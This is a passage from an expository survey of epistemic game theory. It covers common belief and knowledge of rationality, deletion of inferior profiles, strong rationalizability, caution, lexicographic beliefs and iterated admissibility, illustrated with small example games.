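Some beliefs satisfy conjunction only for finitely many events, such as certainty based on probabilities that are not countably additive, as in Postlewaite's number-naming game discussed earlier. Fukuda shows that common belief, if defined through an event F that everyone believes whenever it holds, always implies every finite layer of belief. The converse holds if players believe what follows from their beliefs and their beliefs satisfy countable conjunction, but it can fail without countable conjunction.

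### One more round after infinitely many

The difference between these definitions can affect the outcome of a game, as in this variant of Postlewaite's game. Row and Column can each pass or name a whole number, 0 or higher. A player who passes gets 1. A player who names a number gets 2 if the other player names a lower number, and 0 otherwise. Row can also bet that Column will name a number, which gets her 2 if he does and 0 if he passes.

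For Column, passing strictly dominates naming 0, and later rounds delete 1, 2 and every number after that in turn, much as in Postlewaite's game. Betting survives all these rounds because Column always has numbers left to name, and against them betting gives the maximum payoff of 2. But after infinitely many rounds, Column can only pass. Betting then gives 0 and passing gives 1, so one further round deletes betting.

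Theorists call such a procedure transfinite. After each infinite sequence of rounds, we keep only the strategies that survived all of them and continue deleting. Apt and Zvesper report that in 1994 Barton Lipman constructed a two-player game where, as here, a round after the first infinite sequence removes more strategies. They also cite a 1998 result by Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet that there is no general limit to how far past the first infinite sequence the analysis may have to go.

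Suppose Row is rational and believes every finite layer: that Column is rational, that he believes she is rational, and so on. Each layer lets her rule out more numbers, so for each number she believes that Column won't name it. If her beliefs satisfy countable conjunction, she concludes that he won't name any number, and she doesn't bet. If they satisfy only finite conjunction, she can hold each of these beliefs and still be certain that he will name some number, in which case betting is her best choice.

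The definition that uses an event F rules this out. At every state in F, Column names no number, so he passes. Row believes F, and therefore believes that he passes, without having to conjoin infinitely many separate beliefs.

Apt and Zvesper (2010), in *The Role of Monotonicity in the Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games*, use this idea to prove a theorem for games of any size. They assume that the players are rational and that this is common belief. They also assume that a strategy which is optimal, by the player's own standard, against some set of the other players' strategies stays optimal when that set grows. The strategies that players use at the states in F where everyone is rational then form a collection in which each strategy is optimal when the other players are limited to the collection. No round of deletion can therefore remove any of these strategies, however many rounds have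 gone before. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, the largest such collection is exactly what remains when transfinite deletion stops.

The same reasoning works for the threshold rule. If it is common p-belief that both players are rational in that sense, then Column passes at every state in F. Row p-believes F, so she p-believes that passing is better than betting. She therefore doesn't bet, although her beliefs don't even satisfy conjunction for two events.

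## False belief, knowledge and weak dominance

Players who choose at the same time can be certain of something false about each other. If they follow the weak qualitative rule, replacing their beliefs with knowledge doesn't change which profiles are consistent with common belief of rationality. Under a slightly stricter rule, the replacement can change them, and in Game 2 it removes half the profiles, whether or not the players have probabilities.

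### Knowledge and the weak rule

In these models, a player has knowledge if her possibility set at every state contains that state, so everything she believes is true. Common knowledge is common belief among such players.

Models of knowledge are a special case of models of belief, so common knowledge of rationality excludes every profile that common belief excludes. Under the weak rule, the two exclude the same profiles, because the model that Bonanno uses to prove property (B) is a model of knowledge. For games with infinitely many strategies, Apt and Zvesper prove that players choose only surviving strategies under common knowledge of rationality, as they do under true common belief.

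### A stricter rule

Under Bonanno's stricter rule, player i's choice of s at state w is irrational if there is another strategy t for which

uᵢ(t, o(w′)) ≥ uᵢ(s, o(w′)) for every w′ in Pᵢ(w), and

uᵢ(t, o(w′)) > uᵢ(s, o(w′)) for some w′ in Pᵢ(w).

In other words, t is never worse than s at the states she considers possible, and is better at one or more of them. The rule still uses only the order of the payoffs. It forbids everything the weak rule forbids, because t meets both conditions if it is better than s at every state she considers possible and she considers at least one state possible.

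The weak rule lets the selfish Sarah of *Golden Balls* split as long as she thinks Steven might steal, because if he does, she gets nothing either way. The strict rule lets her split only if she is sure he will steal.

A player who maximizes expected payoff obeys the strict rule too, since she gives positive probability to every state in her possibility set.

### Deleting profiles instead of strategies

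In Game 2, a weakly dominates b for Row, and c weakly dominates d for Column:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| b | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

If we delete weakly dominated strategies in rounds, the result depends on the order. If we delete b first, c is better than d against a, so we delete d too and only (a, c) remains. If we delete d first, a and b give Row the same payoff against c, so (a, c) and (b, c) both remain.

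Hillas and Samet use a similar game to show that the reasoning behind the first order undermines itself. Row has a reason to avoid b only if Column might play d. But the conclusion of the argument is that Column will play c, and if Row knows that, she no longer has a reason to avoid b.

We can exclude the profile (b, d). If the players chose it and Row had no false beliefs, she would consider d possible, and b would then be irrational whatever else she knew.

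The general procedure works with profiles for this reason. A profile x in a set X is inferior relative to X if some player has a strategy t such that

- t gives her more than her own strategy in x, against what the others do in x;
- t gives her at least as much as that strategy against every combination of the others' choices that appears with it in X.

Iterated deletion of inferior profiles starts with all the profiles, and each round removes those that are inferior relative to the ones left. In Game 2 the first round removes (b, d), because Row would do better with a, and (a, d), because Column would do better with c. The procedure then stops, leaving (a, c) and (b, c).

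Bonanno's example has more steps:

| | f | e | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 0, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |

No strategy strictly dominates another, so the weak rule allows all nine profiles. The first round removes three of them:

- (B, e), because f gives Player 2 more than e against B and the same against A and C;
- (C, e), because d gives Player 2 more than e against C and the same against A and B;
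- (C, f), because B gives Player 1 more than C against f and the same against d and e.

B and C do better than A only against e. Once (B, e) and (C, e) are gone, B remains only with d and f, and C only with d. A gives Player 1 more in all these cases, so the second round removes (B, d), (B, f) and (C, d).

That leaves (A, d), (A, e) and (A, f). In (A, e), Player 1 gets 0 and would have got 1 from B or C. But if he also considers d and f possible, neither B nor C is at least as good as A in every case, so A is rational.

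Bonanno's working removes (C, e) in the second round, which delays the removal of (C, d) until the third, but it ends with the same three profiles. Hillas and Samet prove that the order never matters. If a profile is inferior relative to a set, it is also inferior relative to any smaller set that contains the profile, because the second condition then covers fewer combinations. Suppose one order of deletion stops at X, and another order removes a member of X. All of X is still there when the other order first removes a member, so that member must be inferior relative to X. But then the first order would not have stopped at X. The same argument applies with the orders swapped, so both end with the same profiles.

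They also show that if a profile survives some order of deleting weakly dominated strategies, it survives the deletion of inferior profiles. Every Nash equilibrium in pure strategies also survives the deletion of inferior profiles, because no player has a better reply and so the first condition fails. In Game 2, (b, c) is such an equilibrium, but deleting b first as a weakly dominated strategy removes it.

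### The theorem for common knowledge

In a finite game with ordinal payoffs, the profiles consistent with common knowledge of strict-rule rationality are exactly those that survive iterated deletion of inferior profiles.

For property (A), suppose rationality is common knowledge at w₀.

1. Assume that at every state reachable from w₀ the players choose a profile that survives the first m rounds. This is trivially true when m is 0.
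2. Suppose that at some reachable state w they choose a profile x that the next round removes, because of player i's strategy t. At every state she considers possible, she makes the same choice as at w, and the players choose a profile that survived m rounds. So t is never worse than her choice at any of these states.
3. Since she has knowledge, w is one of these states, and t is better there. Her choice at w is therefore irrational, which is a contradiction.
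4. By induction, the players choose surviving profiles at every reachable state. With knowledge, w₀ is reachable from itself, so the actual profile survives.

The third and fourth steps use the truth axiom. Without it, t might be better only at the actual state, which the player has wrongly ruled out.

For property (B), Bonanno again uses the surviving profiles as states, and each player considers possible all those that contain her own strategy. If she were irrational at some state, there would be a strategy t that does at least as well as hers at every state she considers possible and better at one of them. The state where t does better would then be an inferior profile, so the procedure would not have stopped.

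### A false belief in Game 2

Bonanno uses a model with two states to show that the theorem fails for belief:

| State | Row plays | Column plays | Row considers possible | Column considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | b | d | w2 | w1 |
| w2 | b | c | w2 | w2 |

At both states Row is sure that Column plays c, and a and b each give her 1 against c. Column is sure that Row plays b, and c and d each give him 1 against b. So both players are rational at both states, and rationality is common belief at w1. Yet the players choose (b, d) at w1, and Row gets 0 when a would have given her 1.

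The profile (a, d) can arise similarly if Column plays d because he is wrongly sure of b. All four profiles are therefore consistent with common belief of rationality under the strict rule, but only (a, c) and (b, c) are consistent with common knowledge.

Adding probabilities doesn't change either result. Each player in this model is sure of a single state, so a player who assigns that state probability 1 also maximizes expected payoff. If we add the truth axiom, d is again impossible. Row can't rationally play b while assigning positive probability to d, and Column can't rationally play d while assigning positive probability to a.

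Bonanno and Tsakas prove in general that when belief is qualitative and the truth axiom is not assumed, common belief in strict-rule rationality leads to iterated deletion of Börgers-dominated strategies. This is the same procedure discussed earlier for expected-utility maximizers when only their rankings are common knowledge. If the truth axiom is assumed, common belief in strict-rule rationality leads to iterated deletion of inferior profiles.

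A player whose beliefs may be false can have any non-empty possibility set, whatever the others are doing, so her strategy only has to be rational for some such set. The truth axiom rules out false beliefs, so her set must contain what the others are actually doing, and we have to look at the whole profile to judge her strategy.

In Bonanno's three-by-three game, Player 1 can play B or C because he is sure of e, and Player 2 can play anything because she is sure of A. Common belief therefore allows all nine profiles, while common knowledge allows three.

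In an earlier paper, Bonanno and Tsakas show that deleting inferior profiles never leaves more profiles than deleting Börgers-dominated strategies, which never leaves more than deleting strictly dominated strategies. In games without ties, all three procedures give the same result, because a strategy that is never worse than another is then always better.

### Strong rationalizability

According to Hillas and Samet, Stalnaker introduced inferior profiles in 1994, for players who have probabilistic beliefs and maximize expected payoff. In his version, the strategy t in the definition may be mixed. The profiles that survive are now called strongly rationalizable.

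Stalnaker assumed common belief that everyone is rational and that nobody has a false belief, but he did not impose the truth axiom on the whole model. He claimed that the players would then choose a strongly rationalizable profile. Bonanno and Nehring (1998), in *On Stalnaker's Notion of Strong Rationalizability and Nash Equilibrium*, gave a counterexample and corrected the result.

*Golden Balls* illustrates the problem. Suppose Sarah and Steven are both selfish. The profile in which both split is inferior, because stealing would give either of them more and never gives less. The other three profiles survive. Now consider this model:

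| State | Sarah | Steven | Sarah considers possible | Steven considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | split | split | w2 | w3 |
| w2 | split | steal | w2 | w2 |
| w3 | steal | split | w3 | w3 |

At w1 each player is sure that the other will steal, and so expects to get nothing whether they split or steal. Splitting is therefore rational. At w2 and w3 both players are rational and right about everything, so at w1 it is common belief that everyone is rational and that nobody has a false belief. But both players split at w1, so each is wrong about the other and gets $50,000.

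As Battigalli and Bonanno state the corrected theorem, Stalnaker's assumptions imply only a common belief that the profile is strongly rationalizable. For the profile to actually be strongly rationalizable, the players' beliefs must also be true at the actual state. Trost shows that one player having true beliefs there is enough. If Sarah considers the actual state possible, it is one of the reachable states, so everything that is common belief is true there. Steven is then also rational and has no false beliefs.

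Trost's theorems also separate the effect of true beliefs from that of payoffs. Suppose that one player has true beliefs and that there is common belief in rationality, in true beliefs and in each player's awareness of her own choice. If there is also common belief that players maximize expected utility, with any increasing utility function, the result is the pure-strategy form of the deletion of inferior profiles. If they maximize expected payoff, the result is strong rationalizability. In Trost's three-column game with a safe strategy, four profiles survive in the first case, and three of them include the safe strategy. Only one survives in the second, and it doesn't include the safe strategy.

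Here is how many profiles each set of assumptions allows in the games discussed so far, with payoffs taken as cardinal where players maximize expected payoff:

| Assumption | Game 1 | Game 2 | Three-by-three game | *Golden Balls*, both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rule, common belief or knowledge | 6 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Strict rule, common belief | 6 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Strict rule, common knowledge | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
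| Expected payoff, common belief | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Expected payoff, common knowledge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In Game 1 only the move to expected payoffs matters, and in the other three games only truth does.

The two can also interact. Suppose Row has these payoffs, and Column gets the same payoff whatever happens:

| | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| M | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

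If Row is sure that Column won't play c3, and thinks c1 and c2 equally likely, B is as good as T or M. But if Row gives c3 any positive probability, B can't be optimal, because a coin toss between T and M does better against c3 and equally well against the other two. If Column does play c3, Row's belief can be true only if it gives c3 positive probability, so requiring true beliefs rules out (B, c3) for players who maximize expected payoff. Under the strict qualitative rule, this requirement rules out nothing, because none of Row's strategies tie.

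### What it means for probabilistic beliefs to be true

In a finite model, everything a player believes with probability 1 is true exactly when she gives the actual state positive probability. She can meet this condition and still forecast badly. Suppose Column plays d in Game 2 and Row gave that a probability of one in a million. Row has no false beliefs, and her expected payoff from a is one millionth higher than from b, which is enough to make b irrational.

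This definition doesn't carry over to infinite models in which each state has probability 0, because whichever state is actual, the player is certain that it isn't.

Requiring beliefs to be true also restricts what players can believe about each other. Battigalli and Bonanno cite Stalnaker's example of a cat that may have eaten a canary. Alice can believe that Bert believes the cat ate it without believing so herself, but if she knows that Bert knows it, then she knows it too. More generally, one player believes that another has no false beliefs exactly when she shares every belief she attributes to him. In Bonanno's model of Game 2, Column is playing d and believes that Row is sure he will play c, so he believes that she is wrong. Common knowledge rules out that kind of disagreement as well as Row's mistake.

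### Can players choosing at the same time have knowledge?

Row can't check what Column is doing before she chooses. In Bonanno's model she has the same beliefs at w1, where she is wrong, as at w2, where she is right. The truth axiom excludes w1 without giving her any reason to choose differently. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, argues that players' knowledge of each other's strategies conflicts with their choosing independently, and that their decisions should therefore rest on belief.

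Row could avoid ever being wrong about Column's choice by refusing to rule out either c or d. But under the strict rule she would then have to play a, which excludes (b, c) as well as (b, d). Refusing to rule out either choice is a form of caution that goes beyond the truth axiom, under which she can rule out d as long as Column doesn't play it.

The objection has less force if truth is a condition that holds only in some situations. Stalnaker thought that building truth into the concept of belief confused belief with knowledge, and he distinguished this from asking what follows when players' beliefs happen to be true. On the second approach, deleting inferior profiles gives a prediction that is conditional on the players' beliefs being true. It may apply to drivers who all know which side of the road people keep to, since long experience gives them good grounds for their beliefs.

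Two strangers on a game show have no such grounds. If we assume only that Sarah and Steven have common belief in strict-rule rationality, we can delete only Börgers-dominated strategies, and neither player has one. So we can't rule out that both will split, each certain that the other will steal.

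## Caution: taking every strategy of the others seriously

A selfish Sarah can rationally split only if she is certain that Steven will steal. Game theorists call a player cautious if she rules out none of the others' strategies. A cautious player who follows the strict rule never plays a weakly dominated strategy.

When beliefs are probabilistic, caution means assigning positive probability to every combination of the others' strategies. Pearce proved in a second lemma that, in a finite game, a strategy is a best reply to some cautious belief exactly when no pure or mixed strategy weakly dominates it. Theorists call such strategies admissible. Iterated admissibility deletes all the players' inadmissible strategies at once, then repeats this in the smaller game until no inadmissible strategies remain. It gives sharp predictions in many applied games, but it is much harder to derive from common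 belief than the deletion of strictly dominated strategies.

### Caution conflicts with belief in rationality

In Game 2, Row has a reason to avoid b only if she thinks Column might play d. But c weakly dominates d, so a cautious and rational Column plays c. If Row believes he is cautious and rational, she rules out d, so she isn't cautious herself.

The economist Larry Samuelson identified this conflict in 1992, and Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler tried to resolve it in *Admissibility in Games* (2008). It arises with both kinds of belief. If Row's beliefs are qualitative, caution requires her possibility set to include a state where Column plays d, but to believe that Column will play c, she must leave all such states out. If her beliefs are probabilistic, caution requires her to give those states positive probability, but to believe that Column will play c, she must give them probability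 0.

In Game 2 caution alone leads to (a, c), whatever the players believe about each other's rationality. In Game 3 they also have to reason about each other. Row can stay out, which gives both players 2, or go to the opera or the football. If she goes to either, they get nothing unless they choose the same place. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (Catonini and De Vito, 2023) uses these payoffs in an example.

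Game 3

| | opera | football |
|---|---|---|
| out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| opera | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| football | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Staying out strictly dominates football for Row. Once her football is deleted, opera weakly dominates football for Column, because it gives him more if Row goes to the opera and the same if she stays out. Once his football is deleted, Row gets 3 from the opera and only 2 from staying out, so iterated admissibility leaves only (opera, opera). The second deletion requires Column to take Row's opera more seriously than her football, even if he expects her to stay out.

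### Why the usual proof fails

The proof for strict dominance relied on monotonicity, which weak dominance lacks. In Game 2, for example, a weakly dominates b on {c, d}, but the two give equal payoffs on {c}.

Apt and Zvesper generalize this. Suppose deletion removes a profile in which each player's strategy would be acceptable to her if she were sure of what the others do. Then the players can still choose that profile while their rationality is common knowledge. They show this with a very simple model in which each player, at every state, considers only that state possible.

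The profiles (b, c) in Game 2 and (out, football) in Game 3 are examples. If Row is sure that Column will go to the football, staying out is her best choice. If Column is sure that she will stay out, he is indifferent. Apt and Zvesper conclude that in this framework, weak dominance cannot be justified as a "stand alone" concept of rationality. We also have to assume something about what players take seriously.

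### Small doubts

One solution is to replace certainty with near certainty. If Row gives d a probability of 0.001, she is cautious and still 0.999-believes that Column is rational.

Dekel and Siniscalchi use a sequence of assumptions. The first is that every player is cautious and maximizes expected payoff. Each later assumption adds that every player p-believes that the others satisfy the previous one. In any finite game, if p is high enough, players who satisfy all the assumptions play strategies that survive one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones.

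Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg introduced this procedure in 1990, and Börgers derived it from approximate common knowledge of rationality in 1994. Dekel and Fudenberg were interested in players who are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. De Bruin (2008) explains in *Common knowledge of payoff uncertainty in games* that they considered a sequence of games with slightly different payoffs that converges to the original game. A strategy survives their procedure if and only if it is the limit of strategies that survive iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies in such a sequence.

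In Game 3, the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure deletes Row's football and then stops, because Column's opera doesn't strictly dominate his football. This leaves four profiles. Column can choose football if, for example, he thinks Row will stay out with probability 0.98 and will choose opera or football with probability 0.01 each. His expected payoff is then 1.99 from football and 1.97 from opera. If Row is almost sure that he will choose football, she stays out.

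Making the doubts smaller doesn't help. Column prefers football whenever he thinks Row is more than a third as likely to choose football as opera, however unlikely both are. A strict advantage against the strategies that remain outweighs small enough doubts about the deleted ones. But if the advantage is only weak, the player may expect a tie, and then even the smallest doubts can determine her choice.

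How high p must be depends on the game, for the same reason as with p-rationalizability. Dekel and Siniscalchi find this unappealing because it means tailoring the assumption about beliefs to the payoffs.

### Lexicographic probabilities

A lexicographic probability system, which Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel introduced in 1991, removes the dependence on p by making some doubts infinitely small. It is a finite list of probability distributions (μ₀, μ₁, …, μₙ₋₁) in order of importance. The player compares two strategies by their expected payoffs under μ₀. If these are equal, she compares their expected payoffs under μ₁, and so on. She is cautious if every possibility has positive probability under at least one distribution in the list.

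In Game 2, let Row's primary distribution give c probability 1 and her secondary distribution give d probability 1. Her expected payoffs are then (1, 1) from a and (1, 0) from b. The first numbers are equal and the second is higher for a, so she plays a. But if b gave her 1.01 against c, she would play b, however low its payoff against d.

Does this Row believe that Column will play c? By Epstein's definition of belief she doesn't, because what she would get against d affects her choice. Brandenburger and colleagues therefore replace belief with a weaker attitude that they call assumption. A cautious player assumes an event E if she considers it infinitely more likely than its opposite. In a finite model where the distributions don't overlap, this means that for some level j,

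μᵢ(E) = 1 for every i ≤ j, and μᵢ(E) = 0 for every i > j.

So every state in E comes before every state outside it. Row assumes that Column is rational, because c comes before d.

Requiring only that the primary distribution give E probability 1 is simpler, but leads back to the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure, as Brandenburger showed in 1992. In Game 3, Column could rank Row's choices by likelihood with staying out first, football second and opera third, and he would then choose football. So infinitesimal doubts produce iterated admissibility only if their order reflects which of Row's choices could be rational.

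### Assumption of rationality

Assumption can impose that order, but only if the model contains the right types. One model of Game 3 has a single type for each player. Row's type puts Column's football first and his opera second, so she stays out. Column's type has the list just described, so he chooses football. Staying out is Row's only rational choice and comes first in Column's list, so he assumes that she is rational. She also assumes that he is rational, and the same holds at every further layer. Common assumption of rationality therefore allows (out, football), which iterated admissibility excludes.

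We now add a second type of Row, who ranks Column's going to the opera first. Going to the opera is rational for her, but going to the football is not rational for any type of Row. If Column assumes that Row is rational, he must rank this second type going to the opera above every state where Row goes to the football. So he chooses opera, and a Row who assumes that he is rational then chooses opera too.

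Brandenburger and colleagues call a model complete if it contains a type for every cautious lexicographic belief and at least one type that isn't cautious. In a complete model, the strategies consistent with rationality and m layers of assumption are exactly those that survive m + 1 rounds of iterated admissibility.

In an arbitrary model, common assumption of rationality leads to a self-admissible set. Each strategy in the set is admissible both in the whole game and when the other player is limited to his strategies in the set. If a mixture always gives the same payoffs as a strategy in the set, the strategies in the mixture must be in the set too. Game 3 has three non-empty self-admissible sets: (out, football) alone, (opera, opera) alone, and the pair of profiles in which Row stays out.

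Adding types to a model can therefore remove a profile that was possible before, which doesn't happen with probability-one belief. This can happen because a player can assume an event without assuming what follows from it. Suppose she considers x infinitely more likely than y and z, and considers y and z equally likely. She then assumes {x} but not {x, y}, because she doesn't consider y infinitely more likely than z. Assumption does satisfy the conjunction property, so a player who assumes several events also assumes that they all occur.

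### Why some types must be incautious

The incautious types in a complete model may look like a technicality, but the theorem needs them. Brandenburger and colleagues show this with a game they owe to Pierpaolo Battigalli. Column gets 1 from C or R and 0 from L, whatever Row does. Row's payoffs are:

| | C | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| M | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Iterated admissibility deletes only L. Suppose a cautious Row plays D and assumes that Column is rational. What can her list look like?

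1. L is never rational for Column, so her first distributions involve only C and R. D can be optimal under these only if they make C and R equally likely, and then U and M are just as good.
2. The first distribution that includes L must break the tie in favour of D, or at least not against it. This requires it to include R too. With L and R equally likely, for example, D gives 2.5 while U and M give 2.
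3. Under assumption, a distribution that includes an irrational choice of L can contain only states where Column is irrational. So Column must be irrational when he plays R at those states.
4. But R is a best reply to any belief, so he can be irrational in playing it only by not being cautious.

Row therefore has to consider it possible that Column isn't cautious. On this approach, the players can't always have common certainty that everyone is cautious, even though the theory was meant to capture caution.

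### Can the layers go on without end?

Brandenburger and colleagues' theorem covers any finite number of layers. They also prove that common assumption of rationality, which combines all the layers, is impossible in a complete model that is continuous, meaning that similar types have similar beliefs. The only exception is a game in which the players' own choices don't affect their payoffs.

Row would have to assume that Column is rational, that he is rational and assumes she is rational, and so on. In a complete model, each of these conditions rules out some types that satisfy the one before. Row must consider the states that fail a condition infinitely less likely than those that meet it, so each condition uses up another level of her list. Because the list is finite, she cannot assume every condition.

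This hardly matters for a particular finite game, which needs only finitely many rounds and therefore only finitely many layers. But the number of layers depends on the game, just as p did, so we still lack a single assumption about beliefs that leads to iterated admissibility in every finite game.

Barelli and Galanis (2010), in *Admissibility and Event-Rationality*, took the result to suggest that iterated admissibility requires players to have prior knowledge about each other, which would make it stronger than repeated strict deletion. Keisler and Lee (2023), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, showed instead that common assumption is possible in some complete models that aren't continuous, where it leads exactly to iterated admissibility. They trace the difference to how cautious a player must be to assume an event.

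Catonini and De Vito keep the continuous model but change the attitude to cautious belief. To cautiously believe an event E, a player must consider every strategy compatible with E before she considers the possibility that E is false, but she doesn't need to consider every belief that the other player might hold along with each strategy. A finite game has only finitely many strategies, so a finite list can satisfy all the layers at once. They prove that common cautious belief in cautious rationality leads to iterated admissibility in the canonical model, which represents all hierarchies of lexicographic beliefs.

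Cautious belief also removes the need for incautious types. Once Row has considered C and R, states where Column rationally plays R may appear again, alongside those where he plays L. The tie can then break in favor of D even if everyone is certain that everyone is cautious. Catonini and De Vito prove a version of their theorem under that assumption.

### All that a player knows

Halpern and Pass (2018), in *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, derive the same procedure without lexicographic beliefs. They define levels of rationality using an "all I know" operator. Everyone is at level 0. A player is at level k + 1 if she maximizes expected payoff and all she knows about the others is that they are at level k, meaning that she believes they are at level k and gives positive probability to every combination of strategies they could play at that level.

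In Game 3, a Column at level 2 believes that Row is at level 1, so he rules out her choosing football. He must give positive probability to both her staying out and her choosing opera, so he chooses opera. A Row at level 3 is then certain that he will choose opera, so she chooses it too. Halpern and Pass prove that a strategy survives k rounds of iterated admissibility exactly when it is possible at each level from 1 to k, and finite models are enough to show this.

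We have to check each level separately because the levels don't nest. In Game 2, a Row at level 1 thinks d possible and must play a. A Row at level 2 is certain of c, so she could play b. The theorem excludes b because a Row at level 1 can't play it. But no Row can be at both levels, since she would have to give d both positive probability and probability 0.

Halpern and Pass (2019), in *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, accept that this doesn't resolve Samuelson's conflict. Their new version gives each player fallback beliefs. All she knows is that the others are at level k, but if they aren't, all she knows is that they are at level k − 1, and so on. They first express this with lexicographic probabilities, then show that ordinary probabilities can approximate it. A player assigns probability at least 1 − δ to the others being at level k, and at least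 ε to each combination of strategies they could play at that level. If she learned that they weren't at level k, similar bounds would apply to level k − 1.

The approximation works when δ is small enough compared with ε. At level 2 in Game 3, Column believes Row will choose opera with probability at least ε and football with probability at most δ. Choosing opera gains him 1 if she chooses opera and loses him 3 if she chooses football, so he chooses it if ε is greater than 3δ. The beliefs that led him to football under the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure gave each of these two choices of Row's a probability of 0.01. So ordinary small doubts can lead to iterated admissibility in a given game, if some are much smaller than others.

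### Uncertainty about payoffs without probabilities

De Bruin follows Dekel and Fudenberg in considering players who don't know each other's payoffs exactly, but he represents this uncertainty qualitatively. For each outcome, a player knows only that the other's payoff is one of finitely many numbers close to the true one. The numbers are close enough for her to recognize which of his strategies are strictly dominated, but she may be wrong about which of his payoffs are equal, and so about which of his strategies are weakly dominated.

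Rational players in his logic avoid their own weakly dominated strategies. The resulting procedure runs two deletions in parallel. Each player expects the others to play strategies that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies, and she deletes her own strategies that are weakly dominated against those surviving strategies.

In Game 3, Column recognizes that Row won't go to the football, and he knows his own payoffs exactly, so he chooses opera. But Row knows only that his payoffs from opera and football are about equal if she stays out, so she can't rule out that he slightly prefers football. She can therefore stay out or go to the opera.

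| Procedure | Assumptions that lead to it | Profiles left in Game 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One round of weak deletion, then repeated strict deletion | Caution and common p-belief in rationality, with p high enough | 4 |
| De Bruin's combined procedure | Rationality and qualitative uncertainty about others' payoffs | 2 |
| Iterated admissibility | Enough layers of assumption in a complete model, common cautious belief in the canonical model, or "all I know" at every level | 1 |

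De Bruin's procedure can be less strict than the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure. In his own example, it allows a second strategy profile besides the one the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure leaves. His logic also runs into Samuelson's conflict, because a player first treats all the other player's strategies as possible, but later looks for weak dominance considering only those she hasn't ruled out. De Bruin appeals to lexicographic beliefs to explain how she can do both.

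### An ordering in place of infinitesimals

A lexicographic belief does two things. It ranks possibilities, and it gives them probabilities within each rank. Caution needs only the ranking.

Suppose a player sorts the others' combinations of strategies into levels of plausibility, without assigning any numbers. She treats a strategy s as irrational if some pure strategy t weakly dominates it on the top k levels taken together, for some k ≥ 1. In Game 2, Row puts c above d. On the top level a and b tie, but on both levels together a weakly dominates b, so she plays a. She believes that Column will play c, in the sense that he does so at every most plausible state, but she still takes d seriously.

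This works for repeated deletion in any finite game. Suppose the player ranks the combinations that survive every round at the top, those that the last round removes just below them, and so on down to those that the first round removes. The combinations that survive any given number of rounds then fill the top levels of the ranking. So the rule forbids exactly the strategies that iterated deletion removes, if we count only weak dominance by pure strategies. In Game 3, Column ranks both Row's staying out and her choosing opera above her choosing football, so he chooses opera. Row ranks his choosing opera above his choosing football, so she chooses opera too. Ordinal payoffs are enough, and a player with a lexicographic belief that ranks the combinations in the same way never breaks the rule.

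Column's ordering of states still has to come from beliefs about rationality. If Row only has to be cautious and rational in the states Column finds most plausible, he may rank her staying out alone at the top, and her going to the football next. Common belief of this kind gives the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure, with dominance by pure strategies. If he strongly believes in her rationality, he ranks every state where she is rational above every state where she isn't. When the model includes a state where Row is rational and goes to the opera, this gives a second round of weak deletion. In Game 3 the second round is enough, since strict deletion then removes staying out. Logicians have expressed conditions for both procedures in a purely qualitative logic with operators for belief and strong belief.

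*Admissibility and event-rationality* (Barelli and Galanis, 2013) also models caution partly with sets. Its players have ordinary probabilistic beliefs, and use "tie-breaking sets" to choose between strategies that are equally good under those beliefs.

An ordering cannot replace the probabilities within a level. It allows all six profiles in Game 1, while every probabilistic approach to caution leaves only (T, L), because a coin toss between T and M does better than B. The two approaches can also differ at a less plausible level. Suppose Column has a third strategy in Game 1, against which T, M and B all pay Row the same, and Row considers it the most plausible, with L and R together on the next level. The ordering still allows Row to play B. With a lexicographic belief, her secondary distribution would give L and R definite probabilities, and T or M would do better than B.

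## Updating: Bayes' rule and qualitative revision

In most of the games so far, players learn nothing before choosing. In many other games, they first see what someone else did, so we need to know how seeing it changes their beliefs.

### Bayes' rule and intersection

A player with probabilities who learns that E is true updates by Bayes' rule. Her new probability for any event F is

p(F | E) = p(F ∩ E) / p(E),

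provided that p(E) is above 0. A player with a possibility set P simply drops the states where E is false. Her new set is P ∩ E, provided that it isn't empty.

In a finite model, Bayes' rule and qualitative revision by intersection make a player certain of the same events. Let P be the set of states with positive probability. After updating on E by Bayes' rule, a player is certain of F exactly when every state in P ∩ E belongs to F. This is also the condition for believing F after intersecting P with E.

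The intersection rule is also central to the best-known theory of qualitative revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Its guiding idea, conservativity, is that someone who learns something should change her beliefs as little as possible. Under its Preservation postulate, she gives up none of her beliefs if the news is compatible with everything she believes. Shear and Fitelson (2018), in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, cite a 1986 theorem by Gärdenfors that probability-one belief satisfies all the basic postulates whenever the news had positive prior probability.

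### A belief lost to compatible news

With a threshold below 1, Preservation can fail. Suppose Ann is waiting to see whether Bob will join a project:

| State | Bob | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | is rational and stays away | 0.4 |
| 2 | is rational and joins | 0.4 |
| 3 | is irrational and joins | 0.2 |

If her threshold for belief is 0.75, she believes that the state is either the first or the second, and therefore that Bob is rational. Then he joins, which rules out the first state. Her probability for the second is now 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, which is below her threshold, so she no longer believes that he is rational. But his joining didn't contradict that belief, since she thought a rational Bob was as likely to join as to stay away.

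If Ann's possibility set is {1, 2} instead, the news reduces it to {2}, and she still believes that Bob is rational.

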